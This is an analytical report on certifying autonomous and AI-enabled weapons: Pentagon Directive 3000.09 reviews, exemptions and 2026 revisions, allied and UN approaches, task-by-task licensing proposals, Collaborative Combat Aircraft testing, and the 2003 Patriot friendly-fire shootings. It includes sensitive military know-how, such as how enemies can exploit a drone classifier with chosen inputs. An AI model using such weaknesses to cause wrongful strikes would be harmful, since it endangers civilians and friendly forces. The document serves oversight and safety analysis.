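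A legal weapons review checks whether armed forces can lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires one. The United States never ratified the protocol but has conducted reviews since the 1970s. Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. A weapon can pass if it has some lawful uses, so the conditions attached to its approval are important. Lawyers might clear the drone for open desert but not for a motorway. Such conditions resemble a civil operating domain, except that a commander must still judge whether each planned attack is lawful.

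In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone against opponents who adapt. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for major programmes and others it selects. The office is separate from the organisations that develop weapons, which gives it some of the independence that aviation accident investigators have.

### The second review and the exemptions

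In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the reviewers look for results instead of plans. They check that tests covered realistic conditions, that operators understand the weapon's limits, that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly and that someone will monitor the weapon in service. The final legal review must also be complete.

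In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews. The waiver clause doesn't cancel the directive's separate testing requirements. The annual defense act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and to give the reason, the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the act doesn't require another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

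Some weapons don't need the senior reviews at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

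These weapons still need testing and legal review. The exemptions make sense for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop an incoming missile. But the exemptions depend on intended use, whereas civil assurance levels depend mainly on the harm a failure could do. A missile battery that defends an occupied base can still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

### Changes after fielding

Once the drone is in service, testers working under the directive check that a software change hasn't weakened any critical safety feature, and identify new operating states. An operating state is what the system is doing at a given moment. If the drone has five states (transit, search, track, attack and return), a five-by-five table can record which state may follow which. If an update lets the drone go from searching to attacking without tracking the target first, only one of the table's 25 entries changes, but under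 the directive such a change may require another operational test of the whole system.

A modified weapon needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. This requirement is broader than aviation's changed-product rule in one respect, because new enemy countermeasures can also trigger the reviews. But the directive doesn't define "substantially". A service can ask a working group for advice on whether a weapon needs review. As with software updates on cars, the organisation that wants the change is the first to judge how much scrutiny it needs.

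AI-written code raises a similar problem. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that an instruction in force since September 2026 treats such code as unverified and requires people to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

The law is harder to apply when a weapon's software keeps changing. The directive requires legal reviews of modifications as well as new weapons, but lawyers can't tell what has changed by reading a network's weights. Suppose they approved the drone on evidence that it mistook one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. Engineers then retrain it to recognise a new type of launcher, and the error rate rises to one in 100. The drone's purpose, warhead and instructions are the same, but the evidence that supported its legal approval no longer holds.

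A new legal review after every update would be slow, and a single review for the weapon's whole life would soon be out of date. Lawyers could instead state which measured facts their conclusion depends on, such as the error rate for lorries in open country, and require a new review if an update moves one of them past a set limit. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in much the same way. The method depends on testers having up-to-date images of the vehicles civilians drive where the drone will operate.

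### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It imposes a strict form of change control, under which no company may make material changes to an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

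Horowitz told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" and that the Pentagon had already announced a revision. How much the safeguards change will depend on the new text. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the deadline, treated the update as pending. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as in force.

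As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed the revision. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief congressional committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but the briefing does not have to be public. Until a new version is published, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the process.

Other military guidance already anticipates more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. Both can be true, since the doctrine is about the future, but a weapons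 developer would draw different conclusions from each about what officials will eventually approve.

### Congress and the shrinking test office

In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asks how the revised directive will prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops (Gallego, 2026). He warns that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident, which might lead an allied country to restrict American bases or overflights. He also doubts that 90 days allowed enough analysis.

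The Senate Armed Services Committee added its own rules to its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. Weapons would have to let operators intervene and keep records of how they selected targets. A repository would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, though soldiers would need the kind of protection from punishment that pilots have when they report their own mistakes.

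The House version is looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying which commander or operator is responsible for a use of force, according to Basumallik and colleagues. They add that the Senate text doesn't specify whether the existing waiver would remain. Negotiators were still working on a final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats take control of both chambers' committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and Senator Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. He co-wrote the bill that most of the Senate text comes from, so the rules could return next year if this year's negotiators drop them.

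The Senate draft relies heavily on the operational-test office, which has shrunk since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 staff to 46 in May 2025. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Even if a law requires tests against adaptive adversaries, people still have to design those tests and judge whether they were realistic.

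The Senate committee has also proposed a robotics command that would have its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An organisation set up to expand the use of autonomous weapons would then also test them, a conflict of interest like Boeing's on the 737 MAX.

Monitoring after fielding also looks weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 study by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and because some projects were at an early stage, those three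 answers may only mean that nobody had decided yet. But in February, the office that teaches staff the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its 10 posts.

### The counter-drone memorandum

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of weapons and sensors that protect American forces against drones. It covers only counter-drone systems and doesn't replace Directive 3000.09. Some of these weapons are already exempt from the senior reviews because they defend staffed bases against equipment. The memorandum speeds up the safety and legal reviews, which are among the main checks left for those weapons.

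ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, summarises its terms. The nearest civil practices differ from them in important ways.

| Rule in the memorandum | Nearest civil practice | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers must use existing clearances, test results and safeguards from other services or federal agencies when commanders face the same threat | The FAA accepts evidence about a reusable software component in later projects | An FAA applicant must show that the component suits the new aircraft |
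| A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk | A carmaker returns to the authority only if an update affects the type approval | The authority also inspects the carmaker's process for making that judgement |
| Approvers issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk | The FDA can authorise unapproved medical products in an emergency | The FDA's power depends on a formal declaration and ends with it |
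| An approver who refuses must sign an explanation | A civil regulator also explains refusals | A civil applicant normally has to justify approval first |

Reusing approvals saves work and spares commanders a second wait, but reusing them for the "same threat" is risky because the surroundings may differ. Two bases may face identical drones, but an interceptor cleared for a base in the desert could drop debris on houses beside the other one. The rule on safety reviews is narrower. It requires "the same system, configuration and use case", according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement. The second base would need a new review if "use case" includes the surroundings, but might not get one if it only means "shooting down small drones".

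The material-change rule is sensible if the change-impact analysis behind it is good. A reviewer who checks only whether an interceptor has a new function could miss a side effect like the one in Airbus's A320 update.

The case for interim approval is stronger in war than in most civil settings, because leaving a base undefended is also dangerous. But interim approval loses its value if approvers routinely renew it when it expires, because operators will then use weapons for years on evidence meant to cover a few months.

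The memorandum also changes the incentives of the people who approve weapons. It reasonably requires commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. But an approver who refuses has to send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, and Hegseth's office is notified if an approver doesn't respond within 30 days. An approver with doubts therefore has a reason to say yes. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days after the lawyers receive the information they need. The announcement says the memorandum doesn't authorise violations of the law or compromises to public safety, but deadlines can still lead people to ask fewer questions.

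A corrected copy dated 5 November keeps this approach. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it tells officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel who would have supported legal reviews across the Pentagon's drone programmes, and a line saying that the deputy would help coordinate a fielding review. Components now send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's top lawyer through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon didn't immediately explain the changes.

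### Britain and other allies

Britain ratified the 1977 protocol, so it has a treaty duty to review new weapons. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre conduct these reviews at different stages of procurement. Under Defence Standard 00-56, contractors must also supply an assurance case, which the standard calls a safety case. The ministry's 2024 rules for AI, JSP 936, cover its use from planning to disposal.

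The British government says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, and that AI weapons need "context-appropriate human involvement". It has declined to define fully autonomous weapons, and a House of Lords committee argued in 2023 that Britain couldn't make sound policy about weapons it hadn't defined. Without a definition, a British official might call the launcher-hunting drone supervised because its operator can call off an attack, whereas under the American directive it counts as autonomous and must go to senior review. On the other hand, where Britain requires a safety case, the developer must connect evidence to an explicit claim, which an American programme can avoid by completing each step separately.

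In 2021 France's defence ethics committee advised against weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond a set framework, but accepted partly autonomous weapons under conditions. At the UN talks, Australia has described its approach as a "system of control", in which legal review, testing, training and rules of engagement each limit what a weapon can do. NATO's AI principles, also from 2021, include reliability and human responsibility, but each member decides what evidence would show that a system meets them.

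### China, Russia and the UN talks

China and Russia have joined the 1977 protocol, so they have the same duty to review weapons, but neither publishes much about how it does so. In 2018 China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them very narrowly as weapons that, among other things, cannot be stopped once started and can learn beyond human expectations. The launcher-hunting drone would fall outside that definition because an operator can call off its attack. A Chinese paper in 2022 divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which it said should be banned, and "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control.

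Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can find, select and hit targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has reason to stress the danger. Outsiders can't tell what tests the V2U passed before Russia used it.

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The group's drafts would prohibit weapons that can't comply with the law of war and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate.

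The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026. By July 2026 the talks had not met their core goals, partly because countries disagreed about definitions, according to Just Security. Support for new rules is much wider in the General Assembly, where countries vote. In November 2025 one of its committees approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against.

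Even if adopted, a treaty based on these drafts would leave certification to national governments. Each country would test and review its own weapons without having to share their error rates with other countries. In civil aviation, by contrast, a country can refuse entry to foreign aircraft whose certificates don't meet international minimum standards, which gives manufacturers everywhere a reason to meet those standards.

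## Proposals to certify armed systems task by task

The Pentagon's senior reviews assess a weapon as a whole, once before development and again before fielding. Three American proposals would instead tie approval to particular missions, tasks or targets. None is official policy, but the Air Force's newest combat drones are going through tests in a broadly similar order.

### A licence for a machine

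*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Air Force's research laboratory, proposed licensing military machines like drivers. A driver's licence covers certain vehicles and purposes. A motorcyclist needs a separate one, and a basic licence doesn't entitle its holder to run a limousine service. The examiner collects enough evidence for the purpose, rather than proof beyond all doubt that the driver is safe. A machine's licence would list the missions, environments and way of operating that it covers. It would often apply to a team of people and machines, because drones that work well with one operator each may not work well when one operator controls six.

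The process has five main steps:

1. Developers and users state the safety and effectiveness requirements in a form they can test.
2. For each requirement they build a "normative oracle", which scores the machine's behaviour. It consists of an answer key, a grader and a score. It needn't know how to do the task. Choosing a path over rough ground is hard, but recognising that a vehicle has got stuck is easy.
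3. Engineers test the software in a simulated environment, one module at a time and then in combination, before they test the real machine.
4. They assemble "dependability cases", which work like assurance cases but also cover security and effectiveness. The evidence can include proofs, test results, earlier approvals of related claims and the machine's record in similar conditions.
5. The authority licenses the missions and conditions in which it has most confidence, and adds others later.

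Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Wind pushes it off course and spoils its speed estimates, making it likely to hit trees and utility poles. Its first licence might cover light wind over flat ground. The next two would cover either stronger wind or obstacles, but not both, and only the last would cover general operations. The early licences don't combine the two because a drone that can handle wind over a field and buildings on a calm day can still crash when gusts blow between buildings.

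Civil regulators mostly want models that stop learning before approval, but this scheme also covers machines that keep learning in service. A monitor would compare each unit's decisions with the oracle's, and a growing mismatch could trigger a recall of that unit. If retesting supported only a narrower licence, engineers might be able to restore the original software. Upgrades would need relicensing, and changing the requirements during development would mean repeating the engineering and licensing.

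Once engineers build a test into a machine, they need a new outside test to check that test. Tate and colleagues cite a fault in the Boeing 787's position-reporting equipment. Engineers had made a check for misaligned data packets part of the error-handling software. Nobody set a standard for how that software should perform, so the engineers didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the equipment took to recover.

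In 2016 Tate and colleagues considered existing test methods insufficient for deciding whether to field machines that learn. They found few concrete ways to combine licences for modules into a licence for the whole system, and warned that the oracles could contain mistakes.

The hardest part of scoring a weapon's performance is probably establishing the correct answers. On a test range, engineers know which vehicle is the missile launcher because they put it there. After a real attack, often nobody can establish what the weapon hit. A monitor could still score where the weapon flew and when it fired, but it might not be able to score the choice of target, which is what an authority would most want evidence about before widening the licence.

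### Task-based certification

The Department of Defense describes a simpler method in its September 2025 guidebook. Testers divide a complex task into smaller ones and create realistic scenarios with threats and unexpected events. They measure accuracy, time and safety, then adjust both the system and the scenarios and test again. The certifier can approve the system for limited operations first and add more tasks later, but withholds approval for any task on which the system has not been shown to be trustworthy.

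Certifying a weapon task by task differs from checking written requirements one at a time, since a weapon can meet every requirement and still fail its mission. For example, a drone that hunts missile launchers might first be approved only to search and report. An analyst would check each sighting, providing evidence of how well the drone recognises launchers before anyone let it attack one.

A task divided into subtasks still needs to be tested as a whole. If an attack consists of four subtasks and the drone succeeds at each 95% of the time, it completes all four only about 81% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. They may not be, because a poor image can spoil the search, the identification and the final aim together.

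The Department of Defense acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time and money, that scoring complex decisions is partly subjective, and that the method assumes a system will keep improving. The department also suggests using the proficiency standards for human operators as a baseline, but warns that suitable standards may not exist.

The guidebook deliberately leaves out organisational responsibilities, so it doesn't establish who would issue the certificates. Its account of the method gives no pass marks or sample sizes. It covers withholding a certificate but not withdrawing one. The only further reading it offers on the method is a 2014 paper about requirements for information systems. The guidebook also advises letting certification standards evolve with the technology. That is sensible when testers find better tests, but a programme under pressure could use the same advice to lower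 a standard that its weapon had failed.

### Certifying the target and the design

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, starts her argument with human error. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons want every weapon to stay under "meaningful human control", but Cummings objects in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that nobody agrees on what this means. It could mean that a person launches the weapon from thousands of miles away, or that a person watches it until impact and can call it off. In either case, the person may have too little time and information.

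Her first example is from northern Iraq in 1994, when the pilots of two American F-15s mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters into the area, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. In 1999 an American guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, and the target review had failed to catch the error.

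Cummings would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and states under what conditions. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the armed forces show through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. They must also show that it follows the rules of engagement as conditions change and that it resists hacking. Cummings thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings on a map. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents.

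The embassy bombing shows why she wants both layers, because a more accurate bomb would have hit the same wrong building. But her scheme depends on international standards that didn't exist, and she conceded that engineers didn't know how to predict when a vision system would misidentify something. Comparing systems with people is also difficult, because testers would need to know how often pilots misidentify aircraft in the same conditions. Simulator tests may not measure this accurately, since the pilots know that nobody will die.

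Cummings's claims about computer vision are now out of date. In 2019 she called any weapon that relied on machine learning to interpret its surroundings deeply flawed, and showed a network misidentifying a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in unusual poses. This was a fair criticism of the networks of the time, but in 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. It got about 72% right on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, compared with 33% for an older network that did equally well on ordinary photographs. Cummings also considered driverless cars deeply flawed at identifying objects, but Waymo's now have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers where they operate. She wrote that nobody was using offensive autonomous weapons on changing battlefields, but Ukrainian intelligence says Russia has done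 so since February 2025.

Her argument for certification has held up better, because engineers still can't reliably predict which unfamiliar scenes a network will misread, even though average accuracy has risen a great deal.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. According to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025), the manufacturers were to test their own aircraft, testers at Edwards Air Force Base were to evaluate them independently, and an Experimental Operations Unit in Nevada was to assess their use in operations.

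The U.S. Air Force owns a common interface that separates the mission software from the aircraft. It hopes to install the best software from any supplier without redesigning the jet (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*). *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (Air Force Times, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with Collins Aerospace software while a ground operator sent it commands. The Air Force said that Shield AI's software had also started semi-autonomous flight tests on the YFQ-44A, but in the February report Anduril was still looking forward to flying with it. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) reports that six other companies will compete to develop autonomy software.

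The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes an April 2026 flight in which a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' programs. This is good evidence that such programs can be interchangeable, but it doesn't show that a program approved on one aircraft is safe on another, because the program might command a turn that one jet can make but another, loaded with missiles, cannot.

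Weight caused a different problem on 6 April, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the crash to an autopilot error involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was newly developed for the prototype, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Flights resumed after engineers reviewed safety and changed the software. The mission software relies on the autopilot to carry out its commands, so any contract between the two should state the weights and centres of gravity for which the autopilot works.

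Weapons tests came next. DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) describes the sequence of tests for the YFQ-44A. The aircraft first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check its handling. They then checked in simulation that it carried out an operator's weapons commands exactly. In July it fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. Stassis's *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that the missile was inert. The YFQ-42A fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

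Much of what a certifier would want to know is missing from these accounts:

| Step | What the public accounts include | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Flying with separate mission software | One flight of over four hours under an operator's commands | Error rates, and the tests that replacement software must pass |
| Returning to flight after the crash | The general cause and the fact that software changed | Which earlier tests engineers repeated |
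| Firing missiles | The order of the tests and two successful shots | Pass marks and any failed attempts |
| Assessing use in operations | An exercise in Nevada, and another planned for December | Test plans, desired outcomes and detailed results |

The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it wouldn't discuss test plans or desired outcomes before the December exercise and would release limited details afterwards. Secrecy about tactics is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether the Air Force set its thresholds before it knew the results.

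MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the Air Force's operational-test centre observed the Nevada exercise under a new process meant to supply data for fielding decisions earlier than usual. Early involvement gives testers more time to find problems, but it could also leave them relying on scenarios that the users designed to explore tactics rather than to find failures.

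The Air Force says that a human operator makes every decision to release a weapon. In the same announcement, the general in charge of the programme says the tests show that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", as DVIDS reports. The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks the target and the aircraft then carries out the rest of the sequence. But if the pilot could set parameters that allowed an attack on any aircraft in a given area, the jet would come close to meeting the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A certificate for the task would have to specify which parameters a pilot may set.

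The Air Force also awarded production contracts in June, a month before the first missile shot. It wants at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032, according to Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons Bay*. Buying the aircraft doesn't approve them for combat, but officials will find it harder to withhold approval for the aircraft's main task once they have paid for hundreds.

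The Lieber Institute article argues that the common interface also helps lawyers, because simulations and flights with different suppliers' software produce records they can use in a weapons review. It adds that suppliers keep many algorithms secret and that frequent updates make it hard to keep the records current.

### A counter-drone gun in four steps

Suppose an army wants an automatic gun to protect a base from small hostile drones. It could approve the gun for four tasks, one after another. The percentages and other thresholds are illustrative.

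| Permitted task | Evidence needed | Monitor | Withdrawal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Track only**, without ammunition | Flights by drones and friendly aircraft at known positions, among birds; the gun tracks 95% of the drones at 1 km | A separate radar checks the tracks | Operators stop relying on the tracks if the rate falls below 90% in weekly tests |
| **2. Fire with human consent** to each burst | Live firing at target drones; drills that mix false alarms with real targets | A consent switch in the firing circuit; mechanical stops that keep the barrel from pointing at the camp | Return to task 1 after any shot without consent, or if operators approve more than 5% of false alarms in drills |
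| **3. Fire automatically over an empty sector**, with an operator who can stop it | Measurements of where the rounds land; tests of the stop button and the sector's edges | A simple computer checks the barrel's angle and the time; a separate radar blocks firing if a larger aircraft enters | Return to task 2 after any round outside the sector, or if a friendly aircraft enters while the gun is armed |
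| **4. Do the same near friendly aircraft** | All the evidence for task 3, plus about 3,000 representative passes by friendly aircraft without the gun selecting one as a target | A separate receiver checks identification signals, and the gun holds fire if a reply is friendly or unclear | Return to task 3 if the gun selects a friendly aircraft, even if the monitor blocks the shot |

While the gun is only tracking, it can record what it would have fired at. The army can therefore collect evidence for task 4 without endangering anyone, much as regulators use engine shutdowns over land to assess flights over oceans.

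Requiring operators' consent adds protection only if they sometimes refuse. If the gun proposes firing at 1 in 100 friendly aircraft and operators approve half of those proposals, it will still fire at 1 in 200 friendly aircraft. The drills measure this approval rate, which matters because operators can come to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations, as the Lieber Institute article warns.

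For task 3, engineers have to set the monitor's limits inside the real ones. A barrel that turns at 60 degrees a second moves 6 degrees in the 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to stop the firing. In a sector 40 degrees wide, the monitor must act 6 degrees before each edge, which leaves 28 degrees for the gun to fire freely.

By the rule of three, 3,000 passes without an error would give the army 95% confidence that the gun selects fewer than 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft. If the gun makes one error, the army needs about 4,700 passes in total for the same confidence. Even a gun with a tenth of that error rate, 1 in 10,000, would have about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 passes.

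A base with 20 friendly passes a day would collect 3,000 in 150 days, if nobody changed the gun's recognition software during that time. The passes also have to be representative of the aircraft the gun will encounter. If nearly all were by transport aircraft, they would show very little about how well the gun recognizes friendly drones, which look much more like the targets.

Even then, 1 in 1,000 is a poor error rate for a gun that is always armed. Friendly aircraft pass the base 7,300 times a year, so a gun that only just met that limit would select a friendly aircraft as a target about seven times a year. If the monitor independently blocked 90% of those shots, the gun would still fire at a friendly aircraft about once every 16 months. The army could reduce the risk much further by allowing automatic fire only during attacks. If 1 in 100 friendly passes happened during attacks, the gun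 would be expected to fire at a friendly aircraft about once every 140 years.

That last figure assumes that aircraft behave during an attack as they do on a quiet day. But a helicopter might return low and fast from an unusual direction with its identification equipment damaged, and the gun and the monitor could both misidentify it. The army would have to include passes like that in the test, or keep friendly aircraft away while the gun is armed and stay at task 3.

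The approval process would not require the army to follow these steps. American rules would probably exempt this gun from the senior reviews, because an operator supervises it and it defends an occupied base against equipment. The service's own testers, safety board and lawyers would have to insist on the steps, despite pressure from September's counter-drone memorandum to approve such weapons quickly.

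## Whether civil methods hold up in armed conflict

Civil certification depends on six conditions that aircraft, cars and medical devices mostly meet. The machine works in a stable operating domain. People can recognise its failures and count them. It builds up long service in conditions like those it will meet next. Its users report problems openly, an independent regulator can act on the reports, and the machine can switch to a harmless state when something goes wrong. War threatens all six, though more for some weapons than for others. The American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, tested most of these conditions.

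### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its launchers shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic logic to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had worked on early studies suggesting that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. The Army's position changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews had used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles.

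The PAC-3, Patriot's newest interceptor in 2003, missed only one target in ten in developmental tests, according to Boese (2002) in *PAC-3 Production to Continue Despite Program Shortcomings*. FlightGlobal reported that the Pentagon's operational-test office had certified most of those tests as realistic. Soldiers then ran four operational tests between February and May 2002, and something went wrong in every one. The interceptors destroyed two of their five targets, and each failure had a different cause. The general in charge of missile defence recommended deploying the PAC-3 anyway while engineers fixed the faults, because the United States had nothing equivalent.

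Those tests measured whether Patriot hit its intended targets, but exercises had produced worrying evidence that it might also hit friendly aircraft. UPI (2003) describes a 1988 exercise in which jamming blocked radios and the signals that identify friendly aircraft. When friendly fighters strayed into missile zones, Patriot batteries "fired" on them half the time. With the identification signals restored, the rate was 6%. In a simulation reported in 1995, waiting 60 seconds before shooting cut friendly fire by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through, but crews facing a ballistic missile can rarely wait that long.

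On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery fired in self-defence and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the contributing factors:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq, so a descending jet fitted them.
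- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

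The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed existing procedures.

Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before any shot. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track, found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and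 killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command gave a different account, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises. In it, operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, each report made the other operators more confident, and the centre ordered the launch. The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. If Central Command's account is right, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both batteries presumably used the same kind of radar and software and could make the same mistake.

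The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had succeeded against eight of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, and probably against the ninth. Patriot's other two engagements, out of eleven in total, hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the rate of wrongful shootings was only one in 20,500 sorties. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 61,500 friendly flights without a mistake to show that the rate was below one in 20,500.

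Testers could therefore hardly have measured the risk beforehand by counting, but people knew about its causes. The Board noted that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a member of the Army's inquiry later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is more cautious, saying that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of error will occur, but not how many or when.

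Patriot is therefore weaker evidence against civil methods than it first appears. Reusing Safeguard's logic in airspace that contained aircraft was much like reusing Ariane 4's inertial unit on Ariane 5, and engineers doing a careful change-impact analysis might well have questioned it. The Army also mostly failed to act on evidence it already had.

### An enemy who chooses the inputs

A failure rate depends on both the machine and its surroundings. Suppose an armed drone mistakes 0.6% of ordinary lorries for missile launchers, but 40% of lorries with a certain striped tarpaulin. If one lorry in a hundred has that tarpaulin, the overall error rate is about 1%. An enemy who discovers the weakness can raise the rate to 40% without altering the drone, by putting the tarpaulin on every lorry. The enemy benefits because the drone wastes its warheads and because pictures of the dead drivers can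 be broadcast.

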